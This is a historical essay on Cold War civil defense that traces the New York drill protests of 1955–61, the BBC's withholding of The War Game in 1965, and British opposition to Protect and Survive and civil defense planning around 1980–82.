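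The Catholic Workers handed out a leaflet, quoted by CONELRAD, refusing "this order to pretend, to evacuate, to hide". They reasoned that the government knew for certain there was no defense in atomic warfare, so officials must be holding the drill not to save anyone but to instill fear and "prepare the collective mind for war".

Almost forty years later Oakes reached a similar conclusion from Eisenhower's papers. The protesters had not seen those papers, and they overstated their premise, since the Atomic Energy Commission's figures showed that a basement could save many people from fallout. Their case against the drill itself was stronger, because ten minutes in a subway station gave people practice at getting off the street but not at staying under cover for the days fallout would require.

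The pacifist groups also tried to give the acting mayor a letter complaining that such tests "help to create the illusion" that the country could shield people from war. Both this complaint and the leaflet's seemingly opposite charge, that the drills spread fear, could be true if the drills made people more afraid of the enemy and less afraid of a war.

That night Magistrate Louis Kaplan called the defendants "murderers" who had contributed to the deaths of the three million theoretical victims. He set bail at $1,500 each, when bail for the offense was seldom more than $50, according to Arthur Brown's *What Happened on June 15?*, a pamphlet for their defense committee. When he asked the actress Judith Malina whether she had ever been in a mental institution, she answered, "No, have you?" He sent her to Bellevue Hospital for psychiatric evaluation.

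Another magistrate, Hyman Bushel, tried the case in November. The minister A. J. Muste testified that the group had gone to the park determined not to take part in the drill, so nobody disputed the facts. In *People v. Parilli*, Bushel held that the Constitution protects belief absolutely but lets the state regulate conduct. He found 19 people guilty but suspended their sentences, along with those of seven others who had pleaded guilty, because he did not want to make martyrs of them. The defense objected that nobody had prosecuted the baseball fans.

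The New York Court of Appeals upheld the convictions four to three in *People v. Peck* (1959). The majority compared the drill to "a lifeboat drill at sea or a fire drill in a school". The dissenters thought a magistrate had no power to try the case. They did not rule on freedom of conscience, though the judge who wrote for them called the constitutional question "close and difficult". The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in January 1961 in *Peck et al. v. New York* (1961). Only Justice William O. Douglas wanted to hear it.

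### How the protest grew

Most of the 1955 defendants stayed away from the next drills to avoid harming their appeal, and the protest shrank. The table covers the organized protests in New York City. Most of its figures come from Hennacy and from Forest's *Refusing to Take Shelter*, an extract from a biography of Day.

| Drill | Protesters | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| June 15, 1955 | 28 | Suspended sentences |
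| July 20, 1956 | 19 | Five days in jail or a fine |
| July 12, 1957 | 10 | 30 days (Hennacy remembered 50) |
| May 6, 1958 | 9 | Suspended sentences |
| April 17, 1959 | 14 to 19 | 10 or 15 days for repeat offenders |
| May 3, 1960 | 500 to 1,000 | About 26 arrests, five days in jail |
| April 28, 1961 | Almost 2,000 to 2,500 | About 40 arrests |

The estimates for 1960 vary partly because they count different groups of people. In his *Nation* article *Charade of Civil Defense*, Meisler (1960) reported 500 demonstrators, 150 of whom defied the order to take cover. Forest reports 500 people in the park and another 500 on the sidewalks across the street. For 1961, the low figure comes from Marquette University's *Civil Defense Drill Protests* (2009) and the high figure from PBS.

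The protests began to grow with two young mothers who had never met. On the morning of the 1959 drill, Mary Sharmat, an actress, packed spare diapers, put her baby son in a stroller and sat down on a traffic island on Broadway. A civil defense warden called the police, who threatened her with a ticket and then walked away. She had told the newspapers her plan, but no reporter came. The next morning she read that the police had arrested another mother, Janice Smith. Sharmat started telephoning every Smith in the Manhattan directory and found her under her husband's name, Jack. This account comes from a *New York Sun* obituary reposted in *Mary Sharmat; actress* (Hyfler/Rosner, 2004).

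The two women recruited other mothers at playgrounds. According to PBS, the organizers of the 1960 protest asked people to wear their best clothes, bring their children and stand for one belief, that peace is the only defense against nuclear war. Someone who disliked the drills could join for an afternoon without becoming a pacifist. Hennacy, who had gone to jail for several earlier protests, gave most of the credit for the 1960 crowd to Smith and the "scores of women with baby carriages" she brought.

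Students joined the protests too, and in 1960 about 500 sat on the library steps at Columbia University during the drill. *Protesting “For Conscience’ Sake”* (Willever, 2020) studied a much smaller protest that day at Drew University in New Jersey, where six students stood outside the student union. One of them, Robert Goff, recalled wondering whether anyone had noticed. The police came for them nine days later. In 1961, after a rally of about 70 people, seven other students refused to take cover.

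According to NH Radical History's *Nuclear Weapons Protests, 1961*, hundreds of people also protested in Durham, New Hampshire, that year, even though the governor had ordered officials to take down demonstrators' names. The police arrested 18 people.

### What the protesters argued

Muste and the Catholic Workers refused to take cover mainly because they saw civil defense as part of preparing for war. On that reasoning, they would have had to refuse even an effective drill. Muste said they would do everything they could for the victims of a real bombing, but not under a military conscription act. Day also thought of her refusal as penance for Hiroshima.

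The pacifists claimed that the drill was part of military strategy, and the Court of Appeals replied that taking shelter is purely defensive. But a month before the 1955 drill, Eisenhower had told federal agencies in his *Memorandum to Federal Agencies Directing Participation in a National Civil Defense Exercise* (1955) that preparedness "can powerfully deter aggression itself". If he was right, the drill was part of military strategy, but this counts against it only for people who also reject deterrence, as the pacifists did.

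People who accepted deterrence could still think the drill was useless, because New Yorkers practiced going indoors even though officials had emphasized evacuation. In May 1955 the city's mayor told a Senate subcommittee that evacuation was its only hope. The CIA's *Planning for Evacuation and National Test Exercise (Operation Alert 1955)* (1955), a memo to its staff a week before the drill, said the exercise would emphasize evacuation rather than shelter.

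Official estimates from the 1960 drill, which Meisler quotes, were that a simulated attack on New York with three bombs would kill 3.9 million people at once through blast and heat, and another 1.4 million later through radiation. Fallout shelters could have saved only the people who died of radiation, about 26 percent of the dead. Meisler thought this made shelters a poor comfort. But 1.4 million is still a lot of lives, so the estimates are a better argument against promising people safety than against building shelters. The protest committee made roughly that complaint in 1960, saying the drills gave the public a false sense of security, according to The Village Voice's *Norman Mailer Wouldn’t Duck and Cover* (1960).

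The mothers also worried about what the drills did to children. Sharmat expected the drills to be ineffective, and she objected that they "taught fear and hate towards an enemy". Smith was out with her two toddlers when the police arrested her. Pulse Uganda's *Nuclear anxiety, empty streets and scenes of New York on high alert*, a reprinted *New York Times* article, quotes her as saying she was tired of "being forced underground like a desert rat".

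Civil defense officials had made mothers responsible for keeping children calm and safe, and these women refused to take cover out of that same responsibility. They were awkward opponents because few judges would want to call a woman with a stroller a murderer. But an equally devoted mother might decide that a drill was worth ten minutes if it had even a small chance of saving her child.

### Did the protests end the drills?

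There was no Operation Alert in 1962. Hennacy wrote, "We had won," though he admits that the protesters did not win in court. Forest calls the 1961 protest "a stunning defeat" for officials. Neither quotes an official explanation for ending the drills, and the government had other reasons to stop.

CONELRAD attributes the decision to a request from the New York City police, but gives no source. The police do seem to have lost their enthusiasm for making arrests. In 1960 they arrested 26 people, apparently at random, and left Day, Hennacy and the other well-known leaders alone. Arresting everyone would have meant carrying off hundreds of people, some with babies, but arresting only a few showed the rest that they could ignore the law. If the police did ask for an end to the drills, the protests were probably the reason, so this explanation supports Hennacy's claim.

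Officials' own doubts explain less about why the drills ended. Eisenhower had private doubts from 1955, yet the drills continued for six more years. By 1960, few people in Washington were making much effort. Congress ignored that year's drill, Eisenhower spent the day elsewhere, and the director of civil defense was the only top official to leave for his command post. New Jersey's governor also had doubts. One of the Drew students arrested under the state's civil defense law had been holding a sign that quoted the governor calling the shelter program "a cruel deception".

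Kennedy's turn to fallout shelters in 1961 is a more serious rival explanation, but it does not explain why officials gave up compulsory public drills altogether. Missiles had made the evacuations rehearsed in the exercises impractical, and the Pentagon's new civil defense office may simply have dropped its predecessor's program. But people have more reason to take part in drills when there are public shelters they need to practice reaching.

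The protests probably did the most to end the compulsory drills, though the change of administration made the drills easier to drop. Operation Alert had to look successful, and the protesters made it look silly, though they numbered only two thousand in a city of eight million. Meisler reported that most Americans still obeyed in 1960, but that year the *New York World-Telegram*, a conservative paper, called the drill an "exercise in futility" that would work only if the enemy planned to drop marshmallow puffs. The crowd at City Hall at least doubled in 1961. Another drill would have risked a larger protest at a time when Kennedy wanted people to take shelters seriously.

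The rush to buy home shelters began three months after the last drill, so the protesters had not turned the country against civil defense. Drills also continued in schools. The National Guardian (1961) reported that in December 1961 women demonstrated against the school drills and for the repeal of the civil defense laws, and that many kept their children home for the day. New York's 1951 act has still not been repealed.

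## Who kept The War Game off television, and why?

During Operation Alert, the White House had to deal with several competing television networks, whereas British ministers had only the BBC until a rival began broadcasting in September 1955. The BBC was formally independent and chose its own programs, but its license gave the government a reserve power to veto them. In the winter of 1954–55, ministers hinted that they might use this power to control what the BBC told people about the hydrogen bomb. Ten years later, the BBC made *The War Game*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kent, and then refused to broadcast it. The BBC denied any outside pressure, and historians still argue about whether that was true.

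### How ministers limited BBC programs in 1955

In the summer of 1954 Nesta Pain, a science producer for BBC radio, proposed an hour-long program on the hydrogen bomb. *Low Conspiracy?* (Goodwin, 2005) traces the proposal through BBC and government files. Pain's superiors approved a factual survey of the bomb's effects that would leave out strategy. She wrote to nuclear scientists for advice, and word of the program reached the government, which was preparing to announce that Britain would build the bomb.

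On December 18 Lord De La Warr, the Postmaster General, asked to see in advance the script of any program with information about nuclear weapons. He pointed out that the government could issue directions to the BBC. Sir Alexander Cadogan, who chaired the BBC's governors, replied on January 24, 1955 that they would be abdicating their responsibilities if they accepted such guidance. But on the same day, the BBC's managers agreed to broadcast nothing about atomic weapons for the time being.

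The two sides settled the matter in person on February 15, the day the American Atomic Energy Commission published its figures on fallout. Harold Macmillan, the Minister of Defence, said the government did not want to keep people in complete ignorance, but he also did not want to encourage the feeling that the bomb was so terrible that taking part in home defense was pointless. He suggested putting the letters away and relying on informal contact with his ministry or with Norman Brook, the Cabinet Secretary. Cadogan agreed.

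Sir Ian Jacob, the BBC's Director-General, then wrote guidance allowing senior staff to broadcast debates about whether Britain should make hydrogen bombs. He was more doubtful about programs on the symptoms caused by fallout, which would need a purpose that outweighed their "horrific impact". That summer the television program *Panorama* invited the physicist Joseph Rotblat to mark ten years since Hiroshima. Rotblat planned to explain that fallout from one bomb on London could reach Manchester and Liverpool, but he refused to appear when the producers told him to leave out fallout radiation. Viewers heard an astronomer talk about spaceships and satellites instead. Pain gave up her program that autumn.

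Rotblat's main figure, 7,000 square miles of contamination, had been public since February, so the BBC was not protecting a secret. Viewers could hear arguments about the bomb but not the facts about fallout that they needed to judge those arguments. The National Archives' catalog lists a Post Office file from these months, *Controversial broadcasts*, subtitled "Government intervention on hydrogen bomb matters". In 1956 De La Warr's successor cited the episode to the Prime Minister as a success for informal consultation.

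### What Watkins filmed

Peter Watkins was 29 and had recently made *Culloden*, an admired film about the defeat of the Jacobite rebels in 1746. He wanted to make a film about nuclear war because, as he says in Television Heaven's *The War Game*, most people had "absolutely no information" about what the weapons did. He exaggerated, since pamphlets and newspapers had described fallout for a decade, but the restrictions of 1955 support his complaint about television.

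Watkins interviewed survivors of wartime bombing in Britain and Germany, and sent government offices detailed questionnaires about their civil defense plans. *Supreme emergency* (Corbett, 2022), a book by a former nuclear submarine captain, describes how the Home Office pressed to be involved throughout, calling itself and the BBC "partners in the civil defence field". Yet when the BBC asked for help, the Home Office declined. It explained in a briefing, reproduced in The National Archives' *Parliamentary question asked in the House of Commons by William Hamilton MP* (1965), that much of the information raised "security considerations".

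Watkins shot the film with handheld cameras and a mostly amateur cast, so it looks like news footage. Official training films usually ended with rescuers, firmly in control, taking casualties to a nearby first-aid post. His film continues past that point, showing far too many casualties to treat and police killing people with hopeless burns. The authorities cremate the dead in large numbers to prevent disease. Food runs short, people loot, and a police firing squad executes rioters.

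Between these scenes, characters such as a bishop and a senior officer sit at desks and repeat genuine official statements about civil defense. Each time, the film cuts to something that contradicts them. Watkins also asked the local people taking part real questions and kept their unscripted answers, which he considered the film's strongest evidence of how little the public knew.

Matthew Grant, the historian of British civil defense, thinks the film may even have been too optimistic. He believes a real war on that scale would undoubtedly have been worse, and that planners could only have hoped their policies would work as well as they did on screen.

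### How the BBC reached its decision

Sir Hugh Greene, the BBC's Director-General, and Lord Normanbrook, who chaired its governors, wanted to shelve the project at the script stage. Huw Wheldon, the executive who had recruited Watkins, won approval for it one step at a time, on the condition that Greene and Normanbrook would see the film before it was broadcast. Normanbrook, formerly Norman Brook, had represented the government at the February 1955 meeting. A month later he had advised ministers not to impress the dangers on the public until they could also describe the protection.

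Greene and Normanbrook watched the film on September 2, 1965, when it was provisionally scheduled for broadcast on October 7. The clearest record of what followed is a Cabinet Office file, which *Who banned The War Game?* (Cook, 2017) presents in chronological order. Someone wrote "HMG Censorship of The War Game" in pencil on the file's cover, but nobody knows who or why.

Within days, Normanbrook approached Sir Burke Trend, his successor as Cabinet Secretary, and said the government ought to look at the film before the BBC decided. In a follow-up letter on September 7, which Goodwin and Corbett both quote, he wrote that the film was made "with considerable restraint" but that broadcasting it could change what people thought about nuclear deterrence. He doubted that the BBC alone should take responsibility for showing it.

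By then the film was in the news. A civil defense officer from Tonbridge, who had given Watkins technical advice, told the *Sunday Express* that the film would have a terrible effect on public morale. Mary Whitehouse, who ran a campaign to clean up television, read this and wrote to the Prime Minister, Harold Wilson, saying that the Home Office should decide whether the film could be shown.

On September 8 Greene and Normanbrook had lunch with Herbert Bowden, the leader of the House of Commons. According to a memo Bowden's private secretary wrote that day, both men "undoubtedly" assumed the answer would be not to show the film. Greene offered to announce, in that case, that the BBC itself had decided a broadcast would be against the public interest.

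Trend and officials from the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Post Office watched the film at the BBC on September 24. According to the BBC's minutes, which Goodwin quotes, they all thought the film would increase support for the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND).

Three days later Trend sent his colleagues a draft on how they might object to the film. He first asked whether they agreed that, compared with many other violent films on television, it was not a "horror" film. They could still object that it was misleading or that showing it would be politically inexpedient. Trend pointed to no errors in its depiction of the attack, but he objected that it ignored the efforts great powers would make to stop a crisis from escalating, and that it was "unfair" about civil defense and people's ability to cope. Politically, the film might cause "alarm and despondency" and revive the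 argument over Britain's nuclear weapons, but he thought this would be an embarrassing case to make.

Trend left the final judgment to ministers, so the draft alone does not prove that he wanted to suppress the film. His next paper strongly suggests that he did. On October 6 he told Bowden that the difficulty for both the BBC and the government was "to think of some reason for suppressing the film" without causing controversy or looking politically prejudiced.

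On October 12 Wilson told Trend and Bowden that the government did not want to give any view on whether the public should see the film. Normanbrook could hear the views of senior officials in private, and Trend could suggest ways to put the controversial parts into perspective, such as following the film with a discussion. Wilson's private secretary noted that the comment in such a discussion need not be blatantly political "if the right people were chosen". The next day the Home Office told Trend that Frank Soskice, the Home Secretary, was personally against showing the film but thought the BBC had to decide.

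Trend and two other officials met Normanbrook on November 5. Trend passed on Wilson's position and described what he called the film's two main defects: its depictions of the approach to war and of civil defense forces in "complete disarray". He said that if the BBC showed the film, it might want to amend it or add a responsible discussion. Normanbrook replied that most "responsible opinion" in the BBC would favor showing it with a discussion, but that he personally opposed showing it. He reported to Greene that "Whitehall will be relieved if the BBC decides not to show it".

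No surviving BBC document records who made the final decision. On November 26 the BBC announced that it would not broadcast the film, that this was its own decision, and that it had not acted under "outside pressure of any kind". The reason it gave was that the film was "too horrifying for the medium of broadcasting". (Corbett writes that the BBC called the film an "artistic failure", but those words are not in its statement.)

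### What ministers told Parliament

At the meeting on November 5, the two sides had also discussed what to say if MPs asked questions. Normanbrook thought the BBC might say that it had consulted the government. Ministers might say that officials had seen the film and conveyed views on how to present it. Both answers would have been more candid than what the public was told.

On November 30 Wilson told the Commons that the government had "not interfered at all" and had "no observations to make" on whether the BBC should show the film, according to Hansard (1965), the official record of debates. Two days later, also according to Hansard, Soskice said he had made no representations to the BBC. In notes prepared for follow-up questions, his officials were ready to admit that officials had commented on the film, though "not in order to influence" the BBC. But MPs could not ask any, because Soskice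 gave his answer in writing.

In January 1966 Roy Jenkins, the new Home Secretary, confirmed that officials had seen the film, but said the Home Office's representative had expressed no view on whether to show it (Hansard, 1966). This may have been literally true, since the record of November 5 shows Trend listing defects and suggesting changes but not asking for a ban. However, it gave MPs little idea of what had happened. They also could not easily judge the film for themselves. One MP complained, in Hansard's *BBC television films scripts*, that he had spent months trying to get the BBC to put a copy of the script in the Commons library.

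### The government cuts the service it defended

When Trend complained that the film was unfair to civil defense, the government was deciding how much of the civil defense program to scrap. Wilson's ministers had taken office during a balance of payments crisis, and in February 1965 they ordered a review to save money. Trend warned in his September draft that the results might be "difficult enough to sell" to the public and to Britain's NATO allies even without the film. Cook infers that Trend feared the film would prompt demands for more spending on civil defense. Another unwelcome possibility, which the officials who watched the film had expected, was that it would help CND, whose supporters mostly wanted less spent on civil defense.

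Jenkins announced the outcome on February 2, 1966, just over two months after the BBC's statement. According to Hansard, he said that sensible preparations "could do much to save lives", but that there was a limit to what the country could afford as insurance. Spending would fall from £24.1 million in 1964–65 to £19.7 million in 1966–67. Konni Zilliacus, a Labour MP, called what remained a "£20 million charade". He reminded Jenkins that the Defence Minister had told the House a year earlier that human life on the island would be extinct within three days of a nuclear war.

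That December, Jenkins announced that he was cutting the Civil Defence Corps from about 122,000 active members to between 75,000 and 80,000. He said in the same statement, printed in Hansard, that the remaining preparations would allow "many millions of lives to be saved" in an attack. In January 1968, two months after devaluing the pound, the government put civil defense on a "care and maintenance" basis. It kept the buildings, most of the equipment and the warning network, but disbanded the Corps and the 14,000-member Auxiliary Fire Service.

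Hugh Jenkins, a Labour MP who had campaigned against civil defense for ten years, congratulated ministers on agreeing at last "that the war game is over". David Ennals, the junior minister who answered him, rejected the congratulations and insisted that an attack would leave millions of survivors who would need help (Hansard, 1968). The government was cutting civil defense because the risk of war no longer justified the expense. Total public spending on it would fall from £25–27 million a year to £7–8 million.

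Cook thinks the government tacitly agreed with Watkins that nuclear war was essentially unsurvivable. The public record doesn't establish that, because a government short of money can cut a program without thinking it worthless. Still, the cuts are hard to reconcile with the claim that civil defense would save millions of lives. If it would have saved five million people in an attack, and the chance of an attack was one in a thousand each year, it would have saved an average of 5,000 lives a year at about £5,200 each. Ministers who believed this would have had trouble defending the cut, unless they thought war was much less likely or expected to have time to rebuild the Corps in a crisis. According to the Institute of Historical Research's summary, Grant argues that money troubles and antinuclear campaigns forced the government to accept that no preparations it could afford would make an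 effective difference.

Sir David Renton, a Conservative, objected that governments had always treated civil defense as part of deterrence because it made the threat to retaliate more credible. Oakes makes a similar argument about the United States. The government evidently disagreed with Renton, since it kept its nuclear weapons but disbanded the volunteers.

### Direct ban, self-censorship or collusion?

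The dispute among historians began in 1980, when Michael Tracey wrote in the *Guardian* that BBC papers suggested Normanbrook had stopped the film. Tracey was working on Greene's biography and thought censorship out of character for a Director-General famous for his liberalism. Greene wrote to the paper three days later that the decision had been his alone. He later claimed that the film had horrified him even more than it had Normanbrook. Greene's son believed that Normanbrook had pushed his father into the decision.

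James Chapman, in *The BBC and the Censorship of The War Game (1965)* (2006), argues that Normanbrook, supported by Greene, was responsible for keeping the film off television. He rejects Watkins's charge of a conspiracy to hide the truth and attributes the decision to a range of institutional and cultural factors at the BBC. Mike Wayne replied that this amounted to defending a broadcaster that was too close to the state. Shaw's *The BBC, the State and Cold War Culture* (2006) is mainly about that closeness and treats the film as one episode in the BBC's long Cold War relationship with the government.

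Cook spreads responsibility most widely, among the BBC's leaders, civil servants and Wilson's ministers. In his account, Wilson was too shrewd to ban the film and instead pressed the BBC to do it. The BBC had reason to worry about offending ministers that autumn, because Wilson was accusing it of bias and Bowden chaired a committee considering whether it should carry advertising. But the evidence that Wilson wanted the film stopped is thin. Cook relies partly on Soskice's suggestion that ministers tell the BBC to accept "full responsibility" for its decision, and nobody repeats that warning in the passages he quotes from the November 5 meeting.

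The files contain no order from the government, so a direct ban is the least likely explanation. Before any official had watched the film, Normanbrook and Greene already expected to suppress it. Wilson then left them free to broadcast it with a discussion afterward, which many of their own colleagues favored, and they chose not to. That is self-censorship, though Trend's criticisms must have made it easier. The BBC and the government colluded mainly over what to tell the public. Greene had offered on September 8 to say that the BBC had acted alone, and in November the BBC and Whitehall worked out together how to answer the press. In an article for The Conversation, Cook calls the censorship "entirely consensual" at the top of the BBC, which seems right.

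In his letter to Trend, Normanbrook was concerned with what viewers might conclude about nuclear deterrence. This is more direct evidence of the motive Oakes describes than anything in the Eisenhower papers, though it concerns a decision to withhold a film rather than a civil defense campaign. The worry was that viewers would lose heart or join CND, and nobody in these documents seems to have expected them to panic. Horror may well have been one of the motives too, especially for Greene, and television, unlike cinema, reaches people at home who have not chosen to see something upsetting. But Trend had ruled out horror as a ground for objecting, and Normanbrook had praised the film's restraint.

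### The film outside television

Watkins had resigned from the BBC by the end of September 1965 and was still working his last weeks there in early November. At the time, he said he was joining the actor Albert Finney's production company and denied that the film was the direct cause, but people later saw his resignation as a protest. He moved abroad for good in 1968 and died in France in October 2025, according to Hoberman's *Peter Watkins, provocateur with a movie camera, dies at 90*.

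The BBC kept the film off television worldwide but let the British Film Institute distribute it to cinemas and film clubs from 1966. It won a prize at Venice that year and the Oscar for best documentary feature in 1967. According to a summary of Corbett's chapter, *The War Game, a case study* (2026), the government stayed out of the public argument about nuclear weapons that followed and left others to make its case unofficially.

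CND hired the film for public halls and schools, and by 1980 was using it widely to recruit members, as World Socialist Movement's *The War Game* reported. Officials had worried that a broadcast would help CND, but keeping the film off television let CND advertise it as the one the BBC would not show. It is impossible to know whether a single broadcast in 1965 would have won CND more support. It would have reached many people who would never go to a disarmament meeting, but Wilson's panel of "the right people" would have spoken after the film.

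The journalist Ludovic Kennedy estimated that as many as six million people had seen the film by 1985, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *The War Game*. He gave the estimate while introducing the film's first television broadcast, on July 31 that year, in a BBC season marking forty years since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By then the BBC had shown *Threads*, its drama about a nuclear attack on Sheffield.

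## Why did both publics turn against civil defense in the early 1980s?

In May 1980 the British government put *Protect and Survive*, its instructions on surviving a nuclear attack, on sale for 50 pence. The Home Office had written the booklet for people who expected war within days. Many who read it in peacetime found it absurd or frightening, and campaigners used it to attack the whole idea of civil defense. The British government wanted people to stay at home. In the same years, Americans rejected nearly the opposite policy, crisis relocation, which would have moved people out of the cities.

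### A campaign for the last weeks of peace

Arnold traces the campaign to March 1974, when the Home Office and the Central Office of Information, the government's publicity agency, were already exchanging letters about a booklet. The advice that people now associate with Margaret Thatcher therefore began under Labour, which had just returned to power. Buscemi (2020), in the thesis *If All Else Fails ... Survival*, links the campaign's simplicity to years of civil defense cuts by Labour ministers.

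Home Office planners called their existing advice to householders, a 1963 booklet, "misleading, difficult to follow, and outmoded", according to *Protect and Survive – Creating the Campaign*, a blog history that draws on Home Office files. In the autumn of 1975 they planned a new campaign around television and radio, with a booklet to support the broadcasts. A company that had animated safety films for children worked on 20 short films, and the actor Patrick Allen read the commentary. The whole package cost £108,000.

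Broadcasters would have shown the films in two stages. Weeks or months before an attack, viewers would have learned what a nuclear explosion was, what the warnings sounded like and why they should stay at home. Films about stocking a fallout room, sanitation and burial would have followed only as war came closer. Every household would have received the booklet late in the crisis. Printing and delivering it would have cost about £1 million, roughly ten times the campaign's budget, and officials also "did not want to alarm the public".

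In December 1975 officials tested the material on council employees in five places, including Sheffield and Ealing. They wanted councils "in full sympathy" with government policy, partly because they feared publicity. The tests measured how much people remembered and didn't require them to build anything. The original proposal limited tests of the shelter-building advice to men, until a Home Office reviewer wrote in the margin that women might have to build the shelters.

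This was a poor test of whether the advice would work, though a better one of whether people would absorb a message about staying put. One Home Office memo made a modest case for concentrating on fallout, on the grounds that the average person, given a choice between being "blasted or frizzled" and risking a lingering death from fallout, would choose the fallout every time.

### How the booklet came to be on sale

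The Home Office printed 2,250 copies and sent most of them to government departments, councils, and police and fire chiefs, William Whitelaw, the Home Secretary, told MPs (Hansard, 1980). Hardly anyone else noticed for almost four years. Then, in December 1979, NATO decided to base new American cruise missiles in Britain and other European countries, and Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. In January *The Times* ran a series of critical articles on civil defense that included some of the leaked advice. One called the state of civil defense a "lethal failure of duty".

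The Home Office received more than 200 letters in seven weeks. MPs asked why nobody could photograph or remove the copy of the booklet in the House of Commons library. Leon Brittan, a Home Office minister, answered on February 20 that the booklet was not secret. He said officials had held it back because they calculated that it would have the greatest impact if people received it when war seemed imminent. He then promised to put it on sale.

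Some people who wanted more civil defense thought releasing the booklet was a mistake. In the same debate, the Conservative MP Robert Banks said he hoped the government would not release it, because the public wanted more realistic advice that it could act on straight away (Hansard, 1980). In March, a Cabinet committee noted that the information was so inadequate that it might be "unwise to actively promote sales". By then, though, journalists had already described much of the booklet's contents, and withholding it would have made it look like a secret.

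### What households had to build and store

The Home Office's *Protect and Survive* (1980) gives instructions for building a shelter inside a shelter:

1. Choose a fallout room as far as possible from the roof and outside walls. Block the windows, and thicken the walls and the floor above with bricks, boxes of earth, books or furniture.
2. Build an inner refuge in that room. Lean some doors against an inside wall and cover them with bags of earth or sand, or use a strong table or the cupboard under the stairs.
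3. Store food for 14 days and three and a half gallons of drinking water per person, or twice as much to allow for washing. Add a radio, a tin opener, warm clothes and covered buckets to serve as toilets.
4. After a fallout warning, stay in the refuge for at least two days, and in the room for perhaps two weeks.

Families also had to take down net curtains and coat their windows with pale paint to reflect the heat. Anyone who moved away without somewhere to stay would get no food or housing from the council in the new area, and their home council might give the empty house to other people. If someone died in the fallout room, the family should move the body to another room, cover it and label it. If the radio had given no instructions after five days, they should bury the body as soon as it was safe to go out.

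Arnold finds that this advice to householders had hardly changed since the 1960s, or even since a 1938 booklet about air raids.

### Why reading it in peacetime changed its effect

A family that received the booklet three days before a war could only follow its advice or do nothing, and leaning doors against a wall is better than nothing, at least against fallout. Readers in 1980 had other options, such as public shelters on the Swiss model, evacuation or getting rid of the missiles. They could reasonably take the booklet as a statement of policy that doors and bags of earth were all the protection they would ever get.

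Publication also disrupted the order in which the planners had meant to release their advice. They had saved burial for the second set of films, but the booklet covered both tinned fruit and the labeling of corpses within eleven pages. It also appeared without most of the broadcasts that should have explained it. In a real crisis people would already have been frightened, and a list of jobs might have steadied them. In peacetime the booklet itself caused much of the fear, and many readers doubted that the jobs would help. Witte's model of fear appeals predicts that frightened people who doubt the advice will reject the message.

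### Did the advice make war more likely?

In January 1980 the military historian Michael Howard made a strategic case for civil defense in a letter to *The Times*. He argued that a limited Soviet strike on the missile bases might cause so much political turmoil in Britain that nobody would believe the country would use its own nuclear weapons. He therefore called protecting a substantial part of the population against such a strike an "indispensable element of deterrence". Oakes attributes similar reasoning to American officials of the 1950s, but Howard argued it openly.

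The historian E. P. Thompson replied in a pamphlet, *Protest and Survive*. He objected that the public would now have to live with "the expectation, as a definite and imminent possibility, of actual nuclear devastation". He thought leaders would find it easier to plan for a limited nuclear war if their people believed they could survive one. He concluded that protest was the only realistic form of civil defense.

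CND made the charge of deception more bluntly. In the CND pamphlet *Civil Defence: The Cruellest Confidence Trick*, Bolsover (1982) argues that the family under the table was the logical end of a policy that began with nuclear bases. He reasons that the bases made Britain a target, so people needed shelters, and a government that could not afford to build them had to tell people to make their own. He compares ministers to ship's officers who whistle up a storm, push the crew overboard and throw them matchboxes to build a raft. He calls the government's hope that some people would survive praiseworthy, but he calls wicked what he sees as its other aim, to accustom people to the idea of nuclear war.

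CND linked civil defense to a readiness to fight, and so did some supporters of civil defense. Brittan told the Commons that civil defense contributed to deterrence. In the same debate, the Conservative MP Archie Hamilton said in support of civil defense that a country prepared to protect its people was readier to risk nuclear war.

CND's claims that the refuge was useless and that it was dangerous are hard to reconcile, however. A useless refuge could make people bolder only if they believed it worked, and CND did a great deal to persuade them that it didn't. Soviet generals were also unlikely to change their plans because British families had bought a booklet. Thompson's argument works better against the serious shelter program Howard had in mind than against *Protect and Survive*.

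### The government's answer

Brittan told MPs that it would do the community no service to say that nothing could be done if war came (Hansard, 1980). Patrick Mayhew, who later took over the subject at the Home Office, argued that civil defense was humanitarian, so someone could support it and still want Britain to give up its nuclear weapons. This is a good answer to the claim that civil defense commits people to deterrence, but it did not match what other ministers said. Officials agreed to leave the connection with deterrence out of *Civil Defence: why we need it*, the government's leaflet replying to its critics. In January 1983 Mayhew wrote to Whitelaw that the main purpose was humanitarian "and must be so proclaimed", but by February Thatcher wanted to argue the case in terms of deterrence again.

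The leaflet came out on November 10, 1981, a year and a half after the booklet, according to Hansard's *Civil Defence* (1981). It said the risk of war was too slight to justify spending billions on shelters. A government working party had estimated in 1977 that shelters for every household would cost £60 to £80 billion, seven to ten times the annual defense budget. David Owen, a former Labour Foreign Secretary, pointed out that ministers had found £5 billion for Trident, a new submarine-launched missile system. His complaint about priorities was fair, though £5 billion would have paid for at most a twelfth of the shelters.

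Families could still buy plans for a private shelter in *Domestic Nuclear Shelters*, another official booklet, published in 1981. Its designs ranged from a covered trench to a buried bunker costing up to £20,000. The BBC built one of the garden shelters for a television program in July 1982. It flooded easily and took several times longer to build than the time given in the instructions.

CND's national membership doubled to 9,000 in 1980, and another 250,000 people belonged to local groups. Bruce Kent, its general secretary at the time, later told Arnold that civil defense was "the best thing the government did for CND". The cruise missiles must also have brought in many of these members, since people could campaign to stop them.

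### The councils refuse

Labour-controlled Manchester declared itself a nuclear-free zone in 1980 and invited other councils to do the same. Thirteen had done so by March 1981, about 60 after the local elections that May, and 155 by the autumn of 1983. They included the Greater London Council and all the Welsh counties, which joined in February 1982. In the House of Lords, Lord Elton compared the councils to a bald man who labels his scalp a "rain-free zone" and expects the label to keep him dry.

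The British government depended on local councils to write its war plans, as it had when Coventry rebelled in 1954, and councils could refuse. In June 1981 Labour's National Executive Committee advised them to do no more than "the bare legal minimum". Ministers could send in commissioners to do the work at a council's expense, but officials doubted that this would succeed against dozens of councils at once. The Scottish Office warned that the public would not support such action until the government had a credible policy for protecting people.

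Councils objected to the plans for reasons besides dislike of nuclear weapons. Huntingdon's council, where Conservatives had a majority, called the plans "absurd" because they included no public shelters, and asked the government to pay for some. The Association of County Councils complained that a policy without shelter or evacuation was not credible. Councils were also losing money for other services, and some resented orders from London on any subject.

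The government had planned a national exercise called Hard Rock for September 1982, the largest since the 1960s. Twenty of the 54 county-level councils refused to take part and seven more agreed only to a limited role, leaving half to take part in full. CND and Scientists Against Nuclear Arms (SANA) prepared a rival campaign, Hard Luck, to show what the imaginary attack would do to each area. On July 14 Whitelaw postponed the exercise, and the government never held it.

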